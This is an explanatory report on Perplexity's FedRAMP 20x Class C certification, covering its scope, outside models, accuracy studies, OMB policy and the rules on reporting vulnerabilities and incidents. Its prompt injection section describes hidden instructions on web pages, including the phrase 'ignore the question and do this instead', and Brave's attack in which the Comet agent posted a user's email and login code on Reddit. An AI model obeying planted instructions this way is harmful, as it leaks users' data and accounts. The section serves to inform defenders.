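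The certification covers Perplexity's Enterprise and API Platform. Staff can use the enterprise product directly, and an agency's programmers can use the API (application programming interface) to send questions from their own software. The product's name suggests that the certification does not cover Perplexity's public service, including the free mode for federal networks that the company launched in 2025. An agency can check this in the certification package before telling its staff which version to use.

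FedRAMP has made the scope of certified products easier to check. On 2 November it added a tab to Marketplace product pages that lists the outside resources within a service's assessment scope. The tab separates resources that have their own FedRAMP certification from those that do not, and shows how the provider uses each one. Since 10 November, the pages have also described each service in the provider's package and given the date it became available. An agency can therefore look up some of what it is getting before it asks for the full package.

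Perplexity applied on the Program path. Its assessor, 360 Advanced, was fairly new to FedRAMP and had announced its designation in September 2024, about six months before GSA launched 20x (360 Advanced, 2024).

According to EconoTimes, 360 Advanced said it had examined the Key Security Indicators within the Minimum Assessment Scope, the automated methods Perplexity used to validate them, and the machine-readable evidence. FedRAMP requires every Class C assessor to examine these. The reported statement confirms that the firm looked at the automation as well as the written explanations, but it doesn't include how deeply the firm tested or how many checks failed. Those details belong in the assessor's summaries, which agencies can read in the certification package.

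360 Advanced also said that the certification has no fixed expiry date and depends on continued compliance, including annual assessments. The Phase 1 pilot certifications initially lasted 12 months. 360 Advanced plans to keep supporting Perplexity's certification, presumably by carrying out some of the annual assessments, so it has a commercial interest in its success.

### What "first" means

Many companies held a Class C certification before Perplexity did. Class C is the most common class in the Marketplace, largely because many Rev5 services hold it.

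Perplexity's was the first 20x certification at Class C to meet all the Consolidated Rules for 2026 (CR26). Other services had reached Class C earlier through the 20x pilots, and by early November ChatGPT, the legal software company Filevine and a dozen other services held Class C certifications from those pilots. FedRAMP had also already granted several full 20x certifications in Class A.

360 Advanced, a firm that Perplexity paid, said in its press release that Perplexity's certification was the first full FedRAMP 20x Class C certification. EconoTimes pointed out that the Marketplace listing does not confirm this, but FedRAMP does in the title of its blog post, *Memo to Milestone: FedRAMP Grants the First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*.

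Full certification differs in substance from pilot certification. Fitzgerald describes the CR26 requirements for Classes B and C as stricter than those of the pilots. She is more credible on this point because her employer holds a pilot certification and would benefit from treating the two as equal, as Bonnie more or less did in its June announcement.

Perplexity was also first in large part because it had more reason to hurry than most of the companies that had been ahead of it. OpenAI already had a Class C certification from the pilot, and FedRAMP gives existing 20x services until 1 January 2027 to start following most of the new rules. OpenAI could therefore keep selling ChatGPT as a Class C product without applying for anything in September. Perplexity was still in Class B, and the Moderate pilot had ended in March, so its only way to reach Class C under 20x was to apply for full certification.

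The order in which companies finished is therefore poor evidence of whose security is better. The first certification does show that at least one company could satisfy FedRAMP under the final Class C rules within two months of applications opening. Until then, it was unclear whether anyone could meet the rules quickly.

### The summer's "Class C" announcements

Several companies had announced Class C certifications months before Perplexity. Anecdotes (2026), which sells compliance software, announced on 30 June that it had achieved "FedRAMP 20x Moderate (Class C) Certification" and had taken part in the pilot. *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (Edwards, 2026) reported on 14 July that Vanta had reached the same class. FedRAMP began accepting applications for full Class C certification 48 days later.

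These companies were using the correct name for their class, because on 4 May FedRAMP had relabelled every Moderate service as Class C, whichever rules it had followed. In a separate press release, Vanta had described its result as a Moderate "authorization" and explained that its Government Cloud product had passed the second pilot. The 2026 rules use the same letters, so the new label made a pilot certification sound as if it had been issued under those rules.

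At first, the Marketplace did not distinguish pilot certifications from full ones. In May, FedRAMP listed Perplexity's type as "20x", the same label a full certification would have carried, although Perplexity had only a pilot certification. On 21 October, FedRAMP began publicly marking pilot certifications, saying it wanted to help distinguish the two groups of vendors. It now lists ChatGPT's type as "20x Pilot".

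For more than five months, a purchasing official who saw "20x" and "Class C" on a listing could not tell from those labels that the service had passed under temporary rules. While only pilot services held Class C under 20x, this mattered mainly to officials who didn't know that the final rules were still to come. Without the change, Perplexity's full certification would have appeared on the Marketplace under the same labels as the pilot certifications. FedRAMP made the change a week before the full certification appeared, and may well have been preparing for it.

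Press releases remain online under their original headlines. FedRAMP did not open applications for full Class C certification until 31 August, so a 20x "Class C" announcement dated before then almost certainly refers to a pilot.

### The February date and the move from Class B

Perplexity's listing gives its certified status "as of" 28 October 2026 but has a "Certified Since" date of 1 February 2026. FedRAMP defines "Certified Since" as the date a service first became certified, so the February date refers to Perplexity's Low-level pilot certification, which became Class B in May.

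FedRAMP updated Perplexity's existing Marketplace entry when it moved up to Class C, since the May listing and the one that Will links to in November have the same package number. The class and status date changed, but the first certification date did not. Both dates are correct, but a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that Perplexity had held a full Class C certification since February, almost five months before FedRAMP published the rules for one. Since July, product pages have included a log of each service's certification history, which should help agencies avoid this mistake.

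To change class, Perplexity had to submit a new application and meet all the Class C requirements beforehand. FedRAMP recommends that providers improve the service and its evidence gradually while in the lower class, then apply once everything is ready. Perplexity had almost seven months to do this between its pilot certification and the opening of Class C applications. It was moving from the pilot requirements to the final rules at the same time as it moved from Class B to Class C.

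FedRAMP published this rule under a heading that lists only the Agency path. Read literally, the rule would not apply to Perplexity, which used the Program path. The heading is almost certainly an editing mistake, because the rule also covers upgrades from Class A, which FedRAMP offers only on the Program path.

Requiring a new application protects agencies from a provider that announces a higher class before building the evidence for it. It also gives FedRAMP a reason to read the whole package again, instead of only the parts that changed. The drawback is duplicated work, especially for a provider that changed little. Perplexity probably duplicated little work, because the rules had changed so much since its first certification that it would have had to rewrite much of the old evidence anyway.

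A provider that finds Class C too expensive to maintain must apply for a new certification to move down to Class B. FedRAMP warns that downgrading or cancelling a certification would have "severe negative consequences" for the provider and its agency customers. It recommends that providers give those customers at least 120 days' notice but does not require it, so an agency that depends on the service may want to write a notice period into its contract.

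An upgrade does not expand an agency's existing authorization. An agency that had approved Perplexity only for searches of public information would have to decide again before allowing more sensitive uses.

### Three authorizations and two agencies

EconoTimes found three authorizations on Perplexity's listing on 2 November, while Will and Fitzgerald named only two agencies, GSA and the Department of Agriculture. Both figures can be correct because the Marketplace counts letters rather than agencies, and one agency can send more than one letter. The total includes ATOs and "authority to use" letters, which an agency can sign when it relies on another organization's authorization of a shared service.

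The extra letter probably came from FedRAMP's office, which may have signed the one authorization listed in May. GSA and the Department of Agriculture would then have each signed a letter for their own use, bringing the total to three. FedRAMP is part of GSA, so a reporter listing the agencies would naturally count GSA once.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm this. The purpose of the programme is for agencies to reuse earlier reviews, and until July the Marketplace showed how many authorizations did so. FedRAMP removed those figures from public view on 17 July, when it updated the Marketplace for CR26, though the total number of authorizations is still shown.

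The totals are also a bad way to compare products. In November, ChatGPT's listing showed one authorization and Perplexity's showed three. The Marketplace is probably missing letters for ChatGPT, since Perplexity is unlikely to have spread further through government than a product that GSA had offered widely and that had been in Class C much longer.

### What FedRAMP and Perplexity announced

FedRAMP acknowledged this gap in its data in *Memo to Milestone* but maintained that pilot products had "already seen wide-scale usage across government". It may be right, since its staff regularly talk to agencies and providers, but it gave no figure that anyone could check. In the same post, FedRAMP attributed agencies' use of 20x products to faster purchasing and assessment and to access to tools they could not get before. It can hardly know how common those reasons are without knowing how many agencies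 use the products.

The "memo" in the title is the July 2024 memorandum in which OMB ordered FedRAMP to grow. In the post, FedRAMP described all its work up to the first full certifications as development, piloting, training and preparation, and called those certifications "the actual beginning of the race" towards a Marketplace of many thousands of services. It acknowledged that 20x had sometimes felt "overwhelmingly fast", especially to people in government, but said the first full certification, in Class A, came more than two years after the memorandum and over 17 months after the launch of 20x.

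Both descriptions are fair. FedRAMP changed its requirements several times within those 17 months, which was fast for agencies that had to keep up. But it was about seven months behind its January 2026 target for opening the Low and Moderate levels to everyone, and the autumn shutdown explains only part of that delay because it lasted about six weeks.

FedRAMP also conceded that 20x would have to keep expanding and improving to reach companies in other industries. Many of the companies in the pilots sell compliance software, and the first full Class C certification went to a well-funded AI company with priority status. These cases don't show whether an ordinary supplier, such as a small maker of scheduling software, can afford to produce the same evidence.

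Perplexity's post was mostly promotional. It named GSA and the Department of Agriculture as agencies that could use the platform, and presented the certification as part of the company's commitment, as an American business, to people who serve the country. Perplexity also wrote of giving them "accurate" technology, although FedRAMP does not certify accuracy.

### The 20x Marketplace on 3 November

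Will's article gives a count of 20x certifications on the day after the announcement. The Class C pilot figure includes ChatGPT, Filevine and the "dozen others" she mentions.

| Class | Full 20x certifications | 20x Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 12 |
| C | 1 (Perplexity) | About 14 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

That makes about 34 certifications, only eight of them full. FedRAMP's own total for early November was 37. New Class A certifications probably explain the difference, since Fitzgerald counted 11 of them by 10 November.

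FedRAMP had received 14 qualifying submissions for the second pilot, the same as the number of Class C pilots. If these were the same services, every company with a qualifying submission eventually passed. As in Phase 1, that would be only weak evidence that the pilot was lenient.

Among the best-known AI services, only Perplexity had a full certification. ChatGPT had a Class C pilot certification, Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B pilot certification, and Anthropic was among the nearly 100 applicants still preparing.

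Surprisingly, nobody had received a full Class B certification, even though FedRAMP had opened applications for Class B and Class C on the same day and Class B has lighter requirements. The 12 services with Class B pilots were under no more pressure to reapply than OpenAI was. New companies may also have seen little reason to choose Class B when Class A is cheaper and Class C suits more agency systems.

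Class A was growing fastest, partly because FedRAMP was closing an older entry route, its "FedRAMP Ready" status. It had stopped accepting submissions for it on 28 July, and most companies that already held the status had until 17 November to convert it to Class A.

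## What the certification says about an AI search service

Perplexity's certification package gives an agency a good deal of information about how the company protects what officials type into its service, but almost none about whether the answers are right. FedRAMP holds an AI search service to the same Class C rules as any other cloud service, and it has certified products as different as training software and licence plate readers.

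### What the rules examine

FedRAMP's 46 Key Security Indicators cover matters such as access, networks, logging, changes, recovery and suppliers. None concerns the accuracy or bias of a service's output, or whether a citation supports the sentence it is attached to. One indicator requires automated testing of changes "throughout deployment", but the tests need not cover answer quality, so Perplexity could switch to a less accurate model and still meet the indicator.

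The rules protect "integrity", but in security that means protection against unauthorized changes. If Perplexity gives the wrong date for a regulation and nobody has tampered with the answer, the answer's integrity is intact. FedRAMP (2026) similarly defines a vulnerability as a weakness that could help someone defeat the protections on a system or its information. A model that invents a court case does not fit that definition if nobody is attacking it.

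FedRAMP's definitions forbid providers to use a generative model's output as "deterministic telemetry", meaning verifiable data about the state of a system. For example, a provider cannot ask a chatbot whether the firewall is working and submit the reply as telemetry. Agencies decide how far their officials may rely on a certified service's answers.

The certification also applies to the service rather than to any particular model. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI had added its GPT-5.6 models to the certified version of ChatGPT Enterprise. Weeks earlier, one of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. FedRAMP classifies significant changes mainly by the security risk they introduce, so a provider might reasonably treat a new model in the same chat interface as a modest change, even if it altered every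 answer. An agency that tests the answers before buying should test them again when the model changes.

### One query, step by step

Suppose an analyst at the Department of Agriculture is preparing for trade talks. She attaches an unpublished memo on the American position and asks which countries restrict US poultry because of bird flu.

She first has to log in. Perplexity's *Getting started with FedRAMP 20x Secure Configuration* recommends that agencies require single sign-on, so that she logs in through her department's own system, and that they automatically remove the accounts of employees who leave. The department has to secure its own side of the login. Perplexity's side falls within the Minimum Assessment Scope, the set of systems the assessment must cover, because an intruder there could read her queries.

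Her question and the memo then reach Perplexity's servers. Both are "federal customer data", FedRAMP's term for whatever an agency or its users supply to a service. FedRAMP's scope rules cover every system likely to "handle" such data, which includes doing anything with it, from receiving it to deleting it. The servers that receive her question and store her history are therefore in scope.

FedRAMP does not count account details, analytics or similar metadata, including Perplexity's own usage records, as federal customer data, although the assessment must cover metadata that could affect that data. A record showing that the department's poultry specialists made 400 searches in the week before the talks might interest a foreign government, even without the text of the searches. FedRAMP notes that an agency's contract can protect more than FedRAMP's definition covers, so a department worried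 about such records should have its contract protect them.

Next, the service searches the web, which is the first step where information may leave the certified systems. Perplexity can contact a website without disclosing who asked the question, but the search terms alone can be revealing, especially if the service draws them from the memo and sends them to an outside search company. Perplexity wrote that the certification brings live web search "within its certified environment", as Will reported. That can be true of the search software, but the pages it finds are outside that environment, and anyone can write them.

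OMB's 2024 memorandum complicates this step because it excludes "search engines" from FedRAMP. Under the scope rules, an excluded product is not part of the certified service. A provider that relied on an outside search engine might argue that it did not have to document that engine. The department should ask Perplexity where the search terms go, because the terms may contain federal customer data.

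The service then gives a language model the question, the memo and passages from the web pages. The memo stays within the scope of the assessment if Perplexity runs the model on systems it included, but if another company runs the model, that company receives the memo.

Finally, the analyst receives an answer with citations. FedRAMP's definition of federal customer data covers what an agency supplies, but it is unclear whether it also covers text the service writes. An answer that quotes the memo contains the agency's data, but one based entirely on public pages might not count as federal customer data until she saves it. If she clicks a citation, her browser contacts the outside website directly, and the site can record her department's network address.

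Many of the remaining risks depend on settings the department controls. Perplexity recommends turning off public sharing of conversations, limiting downloads and attachments, and enabling logs of queries and uploads where available. If the department left public sharing on, the analyst could expose the memo by sharing a conversation, without any failure in Perplexity's security.

### Outside models and the third-party rule

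Perplexity uses outside models, including the OpenAI and Anthropic models that GSA had advertised and, according to FedScoop, Google's Gemini. FedRAMP classes an outside company's model service as a "third-party information resource", its term for anything not entirely included in the assessment scope. The provider must explain and justify its use of any such resource that could affect federal data, but the resource does not need its own certification. FedRAMP was stricter in the first 20x pilot, which admitted only products whose outside services it had already approved. The assessment firm Schellman tells providers that they need a justification and compensating controls for any service that is not certified. As the current rule is written, a certified search service could send officials' questions to an uncertified model company if it justified doing so and explained how it limited the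 risk.

That flexibility is reasonable because modern software often depends on dozens of outside services, some of them trivial. But a model that processes every question is not trivial, and an agency should not assume that Perplexity's certification covers it. The indicators on suppliers help somewhat. They require Perplexity to identify and reduce supply chain risks, monitor outside software for vulnerabilities, and keep comparing its configuration of outside services with the suppliers' own guidance. These checks concern how Perplexity manages its suppliers and do not replace an assessment of the suppliers' own systems.

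Neither Will nor EconoTimes named the models in Perplexity's certified service. An agency can look for them in the Marketplace's "Third-Party Resources" tab, which FedRAMP added on 2 November and which shows whether each resource is certified. The agency can then check the package.

Knowing a model's name will not be enough to tell whether it runs on a certified system, because several companies can host the same model. Anthropic's own service was still uncertified in early November, for example, but Claude was also available through certified cloud providers. OpenAI's pilot certification covers its API Platform, but that would help Perplexity's customers only if Perplexity used the certified version instead of the ordinary commercial one. If Perplexity used Google's Gemini for Government, which was only in Class B, some information from a Class C service would pass through a product with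 a lower level of assurance.

Perplexity lets administrators choose which model providers are available, but recommends keeping the standard set enabled unless an agency's policy restricts it. For connectors, which link to services such as SharePoint and Slack, it recommends enabling only those the agency has reviewed. The same caution makes sense for models, since an outside model company may also receive the agency's data. Perplexity has a commercial reason to prefer the standard set, because a wide choice of models is one of the product's main attractions. An agency that disabled every provider it had not reviewed would have fewer models to choose from but would know where its questions were going.

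### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email. The model receives both the user's question and the page as text and cannot reliably identify which instructions to follow. An attacker can write "ignore the question and do this instead" in white letters on a white background, so the model processes text that a person looking at the page won't see.

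In the poultry example, someone could publish a page about bird flu with hidden instructions for the model to report that a country has lifted its ban. An attacker could also instruct the model to copy the memo's first paragraph into a link's address. If the analyst clicked the link, or the software loaded it automatically, the attacker's server would receive the paragraph. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely and should limit the damage it can do.

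In *Agentic Browser Security*, published in August 2025, Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of the browser company Brave demonstrated such an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarize the page. Comet found the user's email address, requested a login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in their open Gmail account, and posted the address and code on Reddit. An attacker could then have taken over the Perplexity account.

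Brave had reported the flaw to Perplexity in July. Perplexity made a first fix within days, but Brave found it incomplete. After publishing the attack, Brave wrote that the problem was still not fully solved. Perplexity said it had worked with Brave to identify and repair the flaw, and it later released BrowseSafe, a tool to detect hidden instructions. Brave makes a competing browser, so it had a reason to publicize the flaw, but it described the attack step by step.

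The certification covers the Enterprise and API Platform, not Comet, and FedRAMP generally excludes software that agencies install on their own computers. The attack also depended on Comet's ability to act in accounts where the user was already logged in. A search service that only writes answers can do less harm. The difference shrinks if an agency connects the service to Outlook or SharePoint, because the model may then read private files and strangers' web pages in the same conversation.

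No Key Security Indicator mentions prompt injection, but FedRAMP's definitions are broad enough to include it. An "internet-reachable" vulnerability is one that material from the public internet might trigger, even in a system with no direct internet connection. A flaw that lets instructions on a web page cause the model to expose an internal memo fits that definition. If Perplexity found such a flaw, it would have to address it under FedRAMP's vulnerability rules. But the indicators don't specifically require an assessor to test how the model responds to hidden instructions on a web page. An agency that plans to connect internal files should ask whether 360 Advanced, Perplexity's assessor, ran such a test.

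The indicators on access probably offer the best protection. They require the provider to strictly define services' privileges and ensure that each user or device can reach only what it needs. If the model can read only one folder, a successful attack can expose only that folder. The indicator on network traffic is less useful here. The invented company Larkfield could block every outside address it had not approved, but a live web search service has to contact sites nobody has approved in advance.

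### How accurate the answers are

Perplexity has promoted accuracy as a reason for government to use its product. GSA repeated the claim in its November 2025 announcement, saying that the platform "ensures every response is grounded in verifiable sources". Outside tests from that year found frequent failures.

Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools for *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (2025). They gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Overall, more than 60% of the answers were wrong. Perplexity's free version got 37% wrong, and xAI's Grok 3 got 94%. The researchers contacted all the companies, but only OpenAI and Microsoft replied.

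*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on ordinary news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and serious problems with sources in 31%. Perplexity did best of the four, with significant problems in 30% of its answers.

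Perplexity has published a much better figure, 93.9% accuracy for its Deep Research mode on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. These results do not necessarily conflict, because a tool can be good at finding a single fact and still attribute a quotation to the wrong newspaper or leave out important context. Officials need accurate facts, correct attribution and enough context.

Neither outside study tested the certified platform. The Tow Center used Perplexity's consumer products, the broadcasters used free versions, and both finished more than a year before the Class C certification. AI models have improved greatly since then, so their percentages are poor estimates of how the certified service performs now. The studies are more useful as examples of how to test it. The department could take 100 questions its analysts have already answered, put them to Perplexity, and have the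 analysts open every citation. That would take a few days and measure accuracy on the department's own work.

Citations make this checking easier than with a chatbot that gives no sources, but only if someone reads the cited pages. A busy official may take a link after a sentence as proof that the sentence is true, even when the linked page does not support it or is wrong.

### What OMB's AI policies add

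Agencies have separate duties when they use or buy AI, whether or not the product is FedRAMP certified. In April 2025 the White House (2025) announced two OMB memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it.

M-25-21 imposes its strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight and give people affected a way to appeal. The same search service, with the same certification, would not normally be high-impact when used to look up poultry restrictions, but probably would be if a benefits office used it to decide whether applicants were eligible for payments.

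M-25-22 replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI purchases. *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), a summary in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists a preference for American AI, duties to manage risk, and protections for interoperability, which make it easier to change suppliers. The memorandum also directs agencies to bar vendors by contract from training commercial models on non-public agency data without explicit consent. If a service passes questions to other companies' models, the agency should make sure this restriction binds those companies too.

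M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is the memorandum that comes closest to regulating accuracy. It covers large language models, the kind of model that writes Perplexity's answers. According to Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, contracts must require compliance with two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and an agency may terminate a contract if the vendor violates them. Truth-seeking, a term from a July 2025 executive order, means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.

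Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report answers that violate these principles. OMB also said that before using an option to extend an existing contract, agencies should add the terms to it. Perplexity's government-wide agreement predates the memorandum by about three weeks, so an agency that ordered early should check whether its contract includes the new terms. M-26-04 will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

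A contract term is a weaker safeguard than a test because it lets an agency act only after someone has found a problem. Officials are most likely to report answers that offend them or that they already know are wrong, so a plausible error in an unfamiliar subject may go unnoticed. Companies also dispute what the unbiased AI principles should require. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected in August to GSA's revised AI contract clause, including its treatment of those principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

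### Whether certification is enough for routine use

Supporters of quick adoption can point to the legal presumption that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for an agency's own authorization. Officials also use ordinary search engines every day without anyone certifying the results. If their agency delays approving an AI search service, some will put the same questions to public tools with weaker protections, as Perplexity's Jerry Ma argued in 2025. Federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia blamed the government's slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" when the White House announced the April 2025 memoranda. On this view, more testing for every simple use would do more harm than good.

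Sceptics can reply that an AI search service is riskier than a search engine that only lists links. It writes a finished answer, which an official may paste into a briefing without opening the sources, and it may read internal files alongside web pages written by strangers. They can also point to FedRAMP's finding that some agency security officials adopted services without opening the certification package. An official who skips the package may also assume that a certified service gives reliable answers.

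The supporters are right about simple searches of public information. If an analyst asks about published regulations and checks the sources, a Class C certification and an ordinary ATO are enough without a separate accuracy study. The sceptics have the better case once an agency connects its files or lets staff act on answers they have not checked. The agency should then find out which companies run the models, test the service with hidden instructions, and measure its accuracy on the agency's own questions. A day of such testing would cost far more than the subscription, at $0.25 per agency, which may tempt some agencies to skip it.

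## Duties after certification and the next applicants

Once an agency approves Perplexity's service, it relies largely on the company to report problems and changes. Perplexity's Class C certification has no end date, but the company can lose it by neglecting its continuing duties. Since July 2026, FedRAMP has required companies to meet most of these duties to obtain a 20x certification. From 1 January 2027, companies must also meet them to keep one. Existing services have a grace period until their first independent assessment that begins after that date.

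### Quarterly reports and the annual assessment

FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires providers to issue a report to their agency customers every three months. At Class C, the report must summarize:

- changes to the certification package, including those planned for the next quarter;
- major changes to the service, which FedRAMP calls "transformative";
- vulnerabilities the provider has accepted instead of fixing;
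- new advice on using the service securely;
- the agencies that use the product directly;
- any reportable incidents and what the provider learned from them, or a statement that there were none.

The list of agencies could eventually fill the gap in FedRAMP's own data on how widely agencies use 20x products.

FedRAMP recommends that Class B providers also hold a live meeting about each report, and appears to require one for Class C. It discourages providers from inviting third parties other than their assessor, because agencies participate less when third parties are listening.

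Agencies must read every report and consider whether the changes affect the risk they accepted. A large department with 300 cloud services would receive 1,200 reports a year, or nearly five every working day. FedRAMP asks providers to avoid sending them all at the start or end of a quarter, which spreads out the reading but doesn't reduce it.

An independent assessor must examine all 46 Key Security Indicators (KSIs) and every other applicable rule at least once a year. Perplexity's next full assessment is probably due in the summer or autumn of 2027.

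Between assessments, a Class C provider must check its own machines and software at least every three days. That minimum is fairly loose. In the earlier example, the invented company Larkfield left a port open for about three hours and noticed because it ran checks every hour. If it had checked only every three days, it would probably have missed the problem.

Providers must also notify agencies of significant changes when they make them, without waiting for the quarterly report. An agency that wants notice of every new language model should ask for it in its contract.

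### Deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities

FedRAMP's vulnerability rules become mandatory for all Rev5 and 20x services in Classes B to D on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP had planned to wait until June 2027 but moved the date up after the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered agencies in June to prioritize security updates by risk. FedRAMP concluded that the monthly scans most Rev5 providers relied on were "insufficient" for this. The rules were still optional when FedRAMP certified Perplexity in October.

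Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), a provider that finds a flaw must judge whether attackers are likely to exploit it and whether material from the internet could trigger it. The provider also rates the harm to agencies from N0, almost none, to N5, a debilitating effect on more than one agency. A Class C provider should finish this evaluation within five days of detecting the flaw.

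The table shows how long a Class C provider then has to fix the flaw or reduce its likely impact enough to lower the rating.

| Rating | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

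These periods start when the provider completes its evaluation, so the provider could deal with the most dangerous kind of flaw a week after detecting it and still be on time.

The deadlines are also "SHOULD" rules, so a provider may miss them for a documented reason. The provider must still report its activity at least monthly and explain any flaw that is overdue or likely to become so. The table therefore does not guarantee that Perplexity will repair a serious flaw within two days.

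The deadline depends heavily on the provider's own judgment. An N4 flaw reachable from the internet has a four-day deadline if the provider thinks attackers are likely to exploit it, and a 64-day deadline if it doesn't. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgments will count against a provider's certification. It also acknowledges that most flaws found by scanners are unlikely to be exploitable, so a decision to put a flaw on the longer deadline will often look reasonable until someone exploits it.

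If a provider has not fully dealt with a flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, or does not intend to, it must list the flaw as "accepted" and explain why. An AI search provider that treats prompt injection as a vulnerability may have to keep it on the accepted list indefinitely. Agencies would then at least have a written explanation of the remaining risk, which they could use to decide whether to connect internal files.

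FedRAMP also recommends that Class C providers treat a flaw rated N4 or N5 as an incident, even before anyone has exploited it, if it is reachable from the internet and likely to be exploited.

### One incident, from detection to final report

FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* requires providers to report any incident that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The definition leaves out availability, so these rules would not require a provider to report a day-long outage that affected neither.

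Incidents are rated on the same scale as vulnerabilities. The table shows the reporting deadlines for Class C and, for comparison, the first deadline for Class D.

| Rating | Likely effect on agencies | First report | Updates | Final report | First report in Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | Debilitating for more than one | 1 hour | 6 hours | 6 hours | 15 minutes |
| N4 | Debilitating for one, or disruptive for more than one | 1 hour | 6 hours | 6 hours | 15 minutes |
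| N3 | Disruptive for one | 1 hour | 6 hours | 6 hours | 15 minutes |
| N2 | Narrow | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 business day | 1 hour |
| N1 | Minimal | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 hour |

Suppose Larkfield holds a Class C certification and five agencies use its document search. At 09:10 on a Tuesday, an employee at one agency reports that her results include a paragraph from another agency's draft contract. By 09:50, Larkfield's engineers have traced this to a fault in its cache, a temporary store of recent results. The fault has exposed federal customer data, so Larkfield has to report it.

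At 10:00, Larkfield rates the incident N3 because it expects a disruptive effect on one agency. In FedRAMP's flowchart, the reporting clock starts only at this point, so the first report is due at 11:00, almost two hours after the complaint. The rules require a prompt evaluation, so Larkfield could not put it off indefinitely. The report must also include the times of detection and evaluation, so agencies can see any delay.

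Larkfield sends its first report at 10:45. It emails FedRAMP, notifies each affected agency through that agency's own procedure, and posts an update in its trust center. The report describes what happened, lists the agencies likely to be affected, and gives an estimated recovery time for the service.

At 12:30, the engineers switch off the cache. At 14:00, they find in the logs that the fault exposed text from two more agencies, so Larkfield raises the rating to N4, which doesn't change the deadlines. Larkfield's next report, due by 16:45, gives the old and new ratings, the cause and the repairs so far. It sends another at 22:30, even though it has found nothing new, because FedRAMP expects providers to report a lack of progress too.

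At 01:15 on Wednesday, Larkfield finishes deleting the misplaced text and puts a repaired cache into service. The final report is due six hours later, at 07:15.

If Larkfield had not rated the incident promptly, it would have had to treat it as N5, but at Class C, N5 has the same deadlines as N3 and N4. The choice between N2 and N3 matters more. If Larkfield had called the effect "narrow", its first report would not have been due until 10:00 on Wednesday, almost nine hours after the incident ended.

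Perplexity's shortest deadline for reporting an incident is an hour. A 15-minute deadline applies only to Class D incidents rated N3 or higher. Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in July that providers would have as little as 15 minutes to report some incidents. Its earlier account of the spring proposal, *FedRAMP Proposes Major Overhaul of Incident Reporting Requirements, Solicits Feedback* (2026), used an N5 incident at Class D as its example.

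The same account noted that FedRAMP had previously required only a first report, with no updates or final report. Even so, most providers were not following the old procedures properly, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026). The new rules require more reports on tighter deadlines, so FedRAMP will probably have to enforce them more actively. It plans to look for providers that report suspiciously little.

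### How a provider can lose its certification

FedRAMP has already threatened to revoke certifications over unanswered email. In September 2025, it tried to warn providers about compromised Cisco network equipment, but many of its messages did not arrive because providers had neglected their inboxes. It responded by requiring every provider to maintain a monitored security inbox. According to FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026), the requirement took effect on 5 January 2026. FedRAMP tests the inboxes every quarter, and the July 2026 test was the first in which failure had immediate consequences.

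FedRAMP sent the test on 7 July and gave providers a week to complete a form. It followed up four times and asked agencies to help reach the providers they used that had not responded. FedRAMP received responses for 652 services and none for ten. Seven of the ten were in Class C, including products from Accenture Federal Services, CGI Federal and Aruba Networks. FedRAMP published the names of all ten and gave the companies until 4 August to submit a corrective action plan or lose their certifications the next day. They then had until the end of August to carry out the plan.

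FedRAMP's changelog through mid-November includes no notice revoking any of them. Most or all of the companies may have replied after FedRAMP named them.

A service in this position stays certified, but since July the Marketplace has marked it "In Remediation" and shown whether it has a corrective action plan. Agencies can see the problem before FedRAMP decides whether to revoke the certification. A provider without proper incident procedures gets three months to put them in place. Providers that don't meet the vulnerability rules may work under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP says it will then revoke the certification of every service that still doesn't comply.

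Revoking the certification would not cancel an agency's ATO, but the agency would have to decide whether to keep using the service. New customers would have no current certification to rely on.

FedRAMP will find it harder to carry out the March threat than to discipline companies that ignore their email. If a product as widely used as Microsoft's GCC High misses the deadline, FedRAMP will have the same reason to give way as it did in 2024. It may find it easier to act against a new AI search service that few agencies depend on.

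### The next applicants

In early November, Will reported that nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic and Cisco, had begun the 20x process. These products were in the initial implementation stage, and the figure covers every class, not just Class C.

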